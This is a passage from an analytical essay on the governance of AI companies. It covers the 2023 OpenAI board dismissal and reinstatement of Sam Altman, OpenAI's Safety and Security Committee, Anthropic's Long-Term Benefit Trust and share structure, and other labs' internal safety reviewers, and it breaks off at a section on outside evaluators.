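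Four directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, owned shares. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The board governed a nonprofit, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. Yet Altman returned five days later, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) recounts.

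Much of the evidence about those days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused Altman and OpenAI of abandoning the charity he had helped to fund. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, and a summary in Feedbagel's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial* attributes the verdict to Musk having waited too long to sue. The verdict therefore did not settle whether the board had been able to oversee the company. The former directors who testified were also defending their own decision, and Altman disputes their account of him.

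### What the directors knew

Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, report that this did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, a former director who has children with Musk, said the whole board had complained about it.

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said that OpenAI had designed its structure to resist investor pressure, but that the structure worked only if managers kept the board informed. She and her colleagues came to doubt what Altman told them. Their insulation from investors did not help with this, and they were in much the same position as the uninformed overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model.

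The directors learned more when insiders came to them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had collected messages and screenshots about Altman's conduct and passed them to Sutskever. Sutskever used them in a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman denies this, and told the jury he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

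In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the memo only to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but did not think it was feasible until most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened after several directors left for other reasons. In the decision rule, their departures raised w, the chance that an objection would succeed, while Sutskever's own protection stayed the same.

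The directors were not entirely secure in their seats either. Shortly before the dismissal, Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival AI company. Field and Lopatto (2026) report testimony that Altman told Sutskever another director wanted Toner to resign over the paper, and that this director denied having said so. Sutskever recalled supporting Toner's removal at one point. Toner owned no shares, so she had no money at stake, but she could still lose her place on the board.

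The case against Altman had gaps. Sutskever did not check Murati's accounts with the other people named in them, and later said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge was. Toner acknowledged that the board had not heard from Altman or Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and had not consulted investors or customers. The directors had a reason for secrecy if they believed Altman would stop them, but secrecy also meant that almost nobody outside the board was ready to support the decision when they announced it.

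### Five days in November

The four directors signed the dismissal on November 16, 2023, according to The Verge (2026). They made Murati the temporary chief executive. Altman testified that they would say only that he had not been consistently candid. Lopatto and Field (2026) report that he warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied much of its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left with them, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Nadella said at the trial that he had wanted to keep the team together and stop it from starting a competitor. His offer made it much easier for employees to threaten to leave.

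McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup". Executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain Altman's dismissal or resign, and said they would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The board published a statement defending its decision and saying Altman had made it impossible to supervise the company properly. Within days, more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, AIChief reports. Murati and Sutskever signed it.

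Toner also came under personal pressure. According to Fortune (2023), she told *The Wall Street Journal* that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the dismissal might bring down the company, and that she would be breaching her legal duties as a director if she did not resign at once.

The directors also held talks with Anthropic about a merger and discussed making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that the idea was worth considering among difficult options. The talks soon collapsed. Sutskever recalled that the other directors had been more supportive of a merger than he was, which Toner has publicly denied, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

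Altman then returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested while questioning Altman that his conditions for returning had included replacing the directors and getting Nadella's approval for the new ones. Altman's own lawyer later elicited testimony that the outgoing board had formally rehired him and appointed its successors. Fortune (2024) reports that Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when the board also added three new members.

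### Why the board's formal power did not hold

These directors defied the chief executive and lost, so they are not an example of deference. Altman said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had been legally able to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a failure of governance. Molo played the clip to the jury.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority belongs to whoever has the information. At OpenAI, those who could leave also had real authority, because the company's value lay mostly in its researchers and its access to computing power. The board could dismiss Altman, but it could not make the other employees stay or make Microsoft treat a new chief executive as it had treated him.

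A director could therefore reverse Altman's dismissal without thinking any better of him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a director values OpenAI under a new chief executive at 10, OpenAI under Altman at 4, and OpenAI after its staff have left for Microsoft at 0. Dismissing Altman is better only if the chance that the staff stay is above 40%. If the director puts that chance at 90% before the vote, dismissal is worth 9. If the staff's letter lowers it to 20%, dismissal is worth 2, and reinstating Altman is better because it is worth 4.

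The numbers depend on how a director values the company's collapse. A director who valued it at 5 instead of 0 would prefer dismissal whatever the staff did. Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that allowing OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. He disagreed, and said he had not been worried about losing his shares.

The directors badly misjudged the staff's reaction. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Many had money at stake, since OpenAI pays staff partly in shares and the crisis threatened their value. But some had other reasons to object. Murati testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

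A fuller explanation might have kept more of the staff on the board's side. Murati could have told them that her own evidence had contributed to the decision, but Toner said Murati had no interest in doing so. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes Toner as saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". No one can know whether Murati's support would have been enough. Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly in *The Economist* in 2024 that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself, according to Fortune (2024).

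### A committee that began with Altman on it

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in the first half of 2024. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to check his own company's safety decisions. The committee reviewed OpenAI's safety practices for 90 days and then made recommendations to the full board, including one for more independent oversight.

In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman stepped down from the committee that year. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only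 D'Angelo remained on the board.

The committee, together with the full board, gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. This power is more practical than the power to fire the chief executive, which the directors used in 2023. A delay of a few weeks costs the company some revenue, but employees keep their jobs, shares and chief executive, so they have little reason to revolt.

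The committee still depended on managers for much of its information. OpenAI's leaders were to brief it on safety tests before major releases, and it would also meet the company's safety staff. By then it had reviewed the test results for o1, a model that OpenAI released that month. Some of the staff best placed to warn the committee soon lost their teams. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that OpenAI broke up her team at the end of 2024. Kolter said at the trial that other teams had taken on some of the work. Campbell also testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

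### The October 2025 agreements

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to become a conventional company, with the nonprofit reduced to a separate charity. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have gone to court to stop it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

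OpenAI changed the plan after they intervened. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The table lists the terms that matter most to the committee.

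| Matter | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | The committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits | Which decisions count as "safety and security" |
| Information | The chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors receive | How much managers tell the directors |
| Staff | The company supplies the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement | Whether the board asks for staff to serve the committee |
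| Membership | The chair cannot sit on the company's board | How long members serve and on what grounds they can lose their seats |

O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that Kolter said the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had. The main legal gain was that OpenAI could no longer take those powers away quietly, since it must warn California's attorney general before significantly changing them. But OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that fully describes these powers.

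Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped much in 2023, when, according to Toner, managers did not tell the directors enough. The committee's right to stop a release gives managers a stronger reason to answer its questions, because it can withhold approval until they do. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, this works only if the committee can verify the answers.

Neither agreement gives committee members fixed terms or protection from removal. The Foundation's board chooses its own members and those of the committee. Altman sits on that board, and every director in September 2026 except him and D'Angelo had joined as part of the settlement that brought him back, or after it. Co-option was therefore very high by the measure researchers use for company boards, though that measure reflects only when directors joined, not whom they would support in a dispute.

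The company's other shareholders also have some influence. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the campaign group Not For Private Gain explains that shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. They cannot remove Kolter this way because he is not on the company's board. All three colleagues who served with him in 2024 are on it.

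### One group of directors on two boards

The Foundation's control over the company is a weaker check when the same people run both. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors, all except Kolter, were also directors of the company, and Bret Taylor chaired both boards. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors for neglecting safety, nine of the ten people deciding would be judging their own conduct.

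Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties. They may sincerely try to disregard shareholders' interests when a safety question comes up, but the experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that this is difficult.

The Foundation also has a financial interest. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of more shares could make the committee favour speed. The money would go to the charity, not its directors, so it is a weaker temptation than personal wealth. But a director could sincerely believe that a richer Foundation would do more for humanity, and so treat commercial success as part of the mission.

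In October 2025 the news site CalMatters asked OpenAI what would protect the Foundation's independence, and OpenAI did not respond, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held back a model, because its proceedings were confidential. Under oath in May 2026, he said it had formally requested a delay twice (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more information or data before its final review, and waiting for the answers had delayed the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, reports that he also said the company had not pushed back.

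This is the best available evidence that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. The unofficial delays may matter as much as the two formal ones. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied also asked for information much more often than they voted against the chief executive. A manager who cannot answer a question may have to run another test.

Kolter did not say which models the committee had delayed, for how long or why. Two requests in five reviews would suggest a stricter committee than two in fifty. He was also testifying in a lawsuit against OpenAI, where showing that its nonprofit still had real power helped the company.

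Managers may not have pushed back because they accepted that the committee had the final say, which would make w high. They may also have agreed with its requests, or thought the delays too short to be worth a fight. In 2023 the staff and Microsoft resisted a decision that threatened the whole company. The committee's power will face a similar test only if it blocks a release that OpenAI badly needs, perhaps while a competitor is ahead.

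In August 2026, OpenAI also paused part of its own work on Astra, a model that it thought might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. The rules, last revised in April 2025, did not yet specify what safeguards such a model needed, although OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level. Without them, an overseer who had to approve Astra would have had no written standard to judge it by. OpenAI said in August that it would adopt new safeguards and update the rules, and on September 1 it said that it planned to release Astra soon.

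The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay for safety, but it is weak evidence about the committee, whose role in the decisions on Astra is not publicly known. Managers might hold back a model because the committee asked them to, because they expected it to refuse approval, or because they had reached the same view themselves. The second case would be a success for the committee, but a count of its formal requests would miss it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the committee's minutes or testimony from people who were present.

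### Part-time overseers without known staff

Not For Private Gain welcomed Kolter's testimony but argued in September 2026 that the committee might be too weak for its job. The group is not neutral, because it had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and OpenAI had subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, one of the five signers of its analysis, during the Musk lawsuit. But Calvin had told O'Brien in 2025 that Kolter seemed a good choice and that the agreements could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously.

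The group's main complaint was about staffing. The committee's members all work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give out grants and run its operations, and it still had no chief executive. The Daily Journal reports that Molo also questioned Altman about the nonprofit's long period without full-time employees.

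OpenAI's witnesses described a different division of labour. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at the company. Taylor said the company "ensures safety" and the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". On this view, the committee can rely on the company's specialists and does not need its own.

The company's specialists know far more than a few part-time directors could find out alone, but they work for the managers whom the committee is supposed to check, and those managers decide their pay and promotion. An inspector general who had to borrow investigators from the agency under investigation would have the same problem. Even two or three employees who answered only to the committee could read the test results themselves and decide which questions to ask. The agreements entitle the Foundation to request such help, so any shortage of staff may be because its own directors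 chose not to ask for more.

After OpenAI disclosed a serious security incident involving its own models in July 2026, Not For Private Gain asked whether managers had told the committee about the problems that preceded the incident. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, but this cannot make up for a failure to warn the committee earlier. If the committee did not know about the problems, it could not have used its power to stop a release in response to them. If it knew and chose not to act, the question would be whether its members agreed with the managers or deferred to them.

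The group also found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs the bank BNY, and both companies are OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots on OpenAI's models.

These ties differ from an auditor's because the director's company pays OpenAI, not the other way around. A large bank can probably buy AI from someone else, but a firm whose main product runs on OpenAI's models has more to fear from a quarrel with OpenAI and more to gain from the early release of a better model. In the decision rule, both the feared loss and the possible gain would add to k.

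Of the four people OpenAI named to the committee in 2024, only D'Angelo is among the six. His company, Quora, runs Poe, a chatbot service that is a major OpenAI customer. That connection did not stop him from voting to dismiss Altman, the chief executive, in 2023.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Days after the critique appeared, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He helped develop the method of training AI models on human feedback and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI.

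Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining the company's board as well, but the Foundation says he will only observe that board's meetings, without a vote. His arrival therefore slightly reduced the overlap between the two boards.

| | Early September 2026 | After Christiano's appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors | 10 | 11 |
| Also directors of the company | 9 | 9 |
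| Directors of the Foundation only | 1 (Kolter) | 2 (Kolter and Christiano) |

OpenAI had promised both attorneys general that by late October 2026 it would have a second director who served only the Foundation. Christiano appears to satisfy the agreement with Delaware. But the agreement with California calls for a "current" director of the nonprofit to take that role, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

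Christiano's appointment is also evidence about how OpenAI selects its overseers. He would be an odd choice if the board wanted only people who would approve its plans. The Foundation described him as someone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously and has judged the industry's safeguards independently. On joining, he said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem".

Someone with those views is more likely than most directors to think a release is too dangerous. He also has the technical knowledge to notice problems that managers leave out of a briefing. His reputation may give him another reason to speak up, because other researchers would think less of him if he approved something reckless. Reputation also gave the Chinese directors with good press coverage a reason to speak up.

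The choice has other explanations. OpenAI had good reason to appoint someone its critics respected, because the deadline in the agreements was a few weeks away and the company had just been through a damaging summer. Christiano may also agree with the managers more often than his public statements suggest, since he could think the whole industry is taking terrible risks and still judge a particular model safe enough to release.

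He is also only one member. If the four earlier members are still serving and the committee decides by majority, he will need two of them to agree with him to stop a release. If they do not, he can resign in public or take his concerns to the attorneys general. If he only casts a dissenting vote, the public might never learn of it, because the committee keeps its proceedings confidential.

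## Anthropic's trust, and companies without an insulated body

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee sits inside the foundation that controls the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, gave the trustees of a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the power to choose most of its directors. The beneficiary is the public, and the principal is Anthropic's management, led by chief executive Dario Amodei and his six co-founders, who left OpenAI in 2020.

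Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But in Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting such a purpose. The trust is supposed to give the public's interests some weight on the board without relying on shareholders to sue.

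### From the trustees to the board

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US law requires before a stock market listing. Under those plans, the trust's power works in four steps:

1. Up to five trustees serve one-year terms, and the trustees elect their own successors.
2. The trust holds the only Class T share, which carries no right to profits.
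3. That share lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors.
4. The directors supervise the managers, who run the company.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who had advised Anthropic, describes a gradual increase in the trust's power, from choosing one of five directors to choosing three.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they lose no money if a decision halves the company's value, and managers cannot vote them out. But they serve one-year terms, and a trustee who wants another term needs the support of the other trustees. In the decision rule, c is therefore low but not zero, and it depends on colleagues instead of the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company's board chose the first five trustees and that the trustees choose their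 successors. By October 2026, only one of those five, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. OpenAI's committee can hold back a single model, but Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors to do that or replace them, which is a much more drastic step and closer to what OpenAI's directors attempted in 2023.

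The trust may have other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that it can block some major decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

### The founders' share

Anthropic plans five classes of stock, which separate votes from money.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
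|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

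The single Class F share will let the founders decide almost everything shareholders vote on, including who fills the three board seats the trust does not control. A majority of the founders directs the vote. If there is no majority, the share's votes follow those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

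The founders keep this control even if they sell or give away most of their ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly 10% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which weakens their financial motive but does not remove it. At the $1.5 trillion valuation in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, each founder's remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion.

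Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a filing quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article. If that is true, the Class F share protects the mission from investors. It also protects the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check.

Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that independent directors must choose board nominees. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. The trust still elects its own four directors, so her influence should be greatest over the other three seats.

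Once the founders' share disappears, the board will split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms. Replacing a majority through ordinary elections would then take at least two annual votes. Anthropic has long worried about hostile groups gaining control of powerful AI, and staggered terms slow a takeover.

### Who can overrule the trust

Published accounts disagree about who can override the trustees, largely because Anthropic has changed the rules. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critic concluded that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust. Anthropic had described the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to correct it if it went wrong, but the critic objected that the company had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

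Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated summary of an earlier charter, mentions a required majority of 75% of the founders' voting stock or 85% of all votes. Those figures are out of date, because Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, found no clause in the current charter that would let shareholders override the trust. They could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Any way to dissolve the trust without its consent would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

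The S-1 describes a further change, which Anthropic has proposed for the period after its shares are listed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the S-1 in full and concluded that the founders and employees together would be able to overrule the trust (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, October 28, 2026). Until the listing, the September charter and the unpublished agreement apply.

The employees' votes will come from their Class E shares. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that these shares would break ties on some issues. The power to help overrule the trust matters more. OpenAI's employees defeated its directors in 2023, but they had to threaten to resign to do it, while Anthropic's employees would be able to vote.

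Needing employees' support could also restrain the founders. Staff who joined Anthropic because they worried about dangerous AI might side with the trustees in a dispute over safety. But the trustees, who have no financial stake, would then depend on employees with a large one, who may be reluctant to support a decision that would make their shares worth much less.

A trustee with nothing personal to lose can still stay silent for fear of being overruled. Take the overseer from the first section, who values a good outcome at 10 and puts the other drawbacks of objecting at 4, and so objects only when the chance of success is above 0.4. Suppose the trust's directors could stop a dangerous release 80% of the time if nobody could intervene. If founders and employees would then overrule the trust 25% of the time, the chance of success is 0.6 and the trustee objects. If they would overrule it 60%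 of the time, the chance falls to 0.32 and the trustee stays silent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the power to overrule the trust can matter even if nobody ever uses it.

### Jesse Fried on mission guardians

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has studied "mission guardians", bodies that protect a company's social purpose from its investors. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper on these guardians treats Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI, although neither company has resolved the conflict between mission and profit. The key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate its trust, a power that critics of the trust see as a weakness.

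There is a good argument for such an exit. A guardian that nobody can remove may block a company's decisions indefinitely, even when it is wrong, and investors will then look for ways around it. Fortune quotes a prediction that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen their 2025 agreements if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. Outsiders can also monitor an open procedure with a high threshold more easily than private pressure.

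An independent board without much control over the business can refuse to defer and still have little effect, as happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the next year, and sales in the territories continued. The board sued, but a federal judge refused to block the sale.

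The argument for letting someone end the trust depends on who holds that power. Fortune was describing Anthropic before the S-1, when the power appeared to belong to investors. The trust does not check investors, so if they ended a failing trust, they might be correcting an overseer's mistake. Under the new plan, founders would share the power with their employees, and a founder who used it would be removing a check on their own decisions.

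### How the trust has used its seats

The trust was slow to use its power over the board. Longterm Wiki's automated summary dates the last step in the original phase-in of that power to November 2024. By then the trust had elected one director, and it did not have a majority of the board until April 2026.

| Director elected by the trust | Joined the board | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
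| Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent | May 2024 | Left in May 2026 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | May 2025 | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell, former Trump White House official | February 2026 | Safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | April 2026 | Safety and risk committee |

That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, perhaps because of a conflict of interest, and loops reports that the trust had still not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust, one elected by investors, and the two Amodeis. If the trust's three directors had voted together against the other three, they would have tied, and the charter lets the chief executive break ties unless he has a conflict of interest. With a fourth director on their side, they would have won 4–3.

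The trustees may have wanted to choose carefully, and good candidates for such a board are hard to find. Directors also don't have to vote with the people who elected them. But the trust could have filled the vacancy on its own, and its delay gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote in any such split.

The measure of co-option that researchers use for other companies is misleading for the directors elected by Anthropic's trust. It counts all of them as co-opted because they joined after Amodei became chief executive, but he did not choose them. Anthropic's board would be a good place to test whether directors' deference depends on who chose them, because directors elected by the trust and directors elected by others vote on the same proposals. However, outsiders cannot compare their votes while these are private.

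None of the trust's current directors or trustees made their name in AI safety. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, specialized in AI safety, but he left in 2024 and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

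Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees are experienced people with reputations to protect, which may make them harder to intimidate. Stubbs has advised the US government on defence technology, and Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence against the prevailing view in his field. Such experience helps a trustee question a technical claim, but it is less useful for noticing what a safety test has left out. The trustees therefore probably rely heavily on Anthropic's own researchers or on outside evaluators such as METR.

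### A trustee who joined management

In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar's seat was still empty in October.

There is no evidence that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee, and his knowledge of law and international affairs is reason enough for the company to want him. But his move shows that a trustee with no financial stake in the company can later acquire one. If a trustee hopes for a senior post, k should include the risk of losing that chance, as it did for the credit analysts who joined companies they had rated.

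Banning trustees from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave the trust would reduce this risk. Moore and colleagues proposed a similar restriction for auditors. The ban might put off a few good candidates, but people such as Bernanke have established careers and don't need a job at an AI company.

### What the trustees hear, and when

Advance notice gives the trustees a chance to influence decisions before they are announced. loops found that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the company's shares. The trust can then ask its directors to intervene.

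Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has also given the trust a right to information. Under the version adopted in October 2024, managers who decided to release a model after a full capability assessment had to send the decision and the supporting report to the board and the trust before releasing it. The trust can receive safety briefings, ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer. These rights address the lack of information that OpenAI's directors faced in 2022, when one of them, Helen Toner, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

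The same policy let the board approve changes to the rules "in consultation with" the trust. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The trust's formal role in this revision was advisory, so the board did not need its consent. Trustees who strongly disagreed could have tried to replace directors, but the trust had not yet filled a majority of the board seats.

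Two months later, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. This is weak evidence of the trust's power. The Reuters article reprinted by Ya Libnan presents the restriction as one of the company's own safety decisions. Trustees may well have encouraged it in private, but if managers already wanted a limited release, that encouragement would not show what happens when the overseer and the principal disagree.

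There is no publicly known case of the trust opposing Anthropic's managers. It has not publicly rejected a release, removed a director over safety or criticised a decision by the company.

Supporters can reasonably say that a good advisory body should look like this from outside. Trustees who learn of a plan early can persuade managers to change it before a vote. Kahn writes that the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. When Cuéllar became a trustee, Anthropic quoted Shah as saying that Cuéllar's background would help as "we help Anthropic navigate" the spread of AI. Shah is describing an adviser's role, and managers may be more candid with an adviser than with an inspector. In Adams and Ferreira's model of company boards, a chief executive shares more with overseers who seem friendly.

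Critics say the trust has never shown it can win an argument, and point out that nobody outside can read the terms of its power. Besides the trust agreement, loops identified an unpublished "Voting Agreement", which might oblige the trust to choose directors in a particular way. Anthropic's assurances that the trustees are independent do not prove that they are, because the company benefits if investors, customers and regulators believe in its safeguards.

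The available evidence fits both accounts. The trust has real legal power over the board, and its information rights are better than those of OpenAI's old directors. But its slow appointments and the override make it a weaker check than you would expect from its four seats. Publishing the two agreements would show what the trustees can do. Learning whether they defer would take evidence more like Zico Kolter's sworn testimony about OpenAI's committee, such as a record of how often the trustees asked for a change and how managers responded.

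### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Other large AI companies mostly leave safety decisions to their own executives. The table describes the arrangements in the safety frameworks they published in 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2026 and took over its framework.

| Company | Who reviews serious risks | To whom they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils of senior staff, including one for AGI safety | Google's management |
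| Meta | A leadership team, after specialists have assessed the risk | Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The chief executive, with a board committee overseeing policy on responsible AI |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Employees who are each responsible for a type of risk | Elon Musk |

These reviewers work with the people who build the models, so they can see problems earlier than Anthropic's trustees can. They may also have more influence over small decisions. But the company pays them and can dismiss or reassign them, so c is high if they oppose a release that their superiors badly want. Microsoft's board committee is less exposed to that pressure, though its members are ordinary company directors with many other duties.

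Shareholders are a poor substitute for an insulated body at companies where the founder controls most of the votes. Activist investors pressed Meta for years about children's safety. According to Ya Libnan's reprint, the company resisted them before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. The same article reports that SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders.

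Google DeepMind might have had something closer to Anthropic's trust. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders spent years seeking a legal structure that would limit the parent company's control over powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without producing such a structure.

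## Outside evaluators and auditors of AI companies

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trustees get most of their information about a model from the company that built it. Outside evaluators can give them and the public a second opinion. This work covers three different jobs, though news reports often call all of it "auditing".

Evaluators test a model to find out what it can do, such as break into a computer network, and whether it behaves as its developers intend. A compliance check determines whether a company has followed its own safety policy, for example by running the tests it promised before a release. A statutory audit is an audit required by law. A company can pass one of these and fail another. If managers skip the promised tests, the company fails the compliance check even if its model is harmless. A company can also pass that check by following a weak policy exactly, and still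 release a dangerous model.

### Who chooses, pays and publishes

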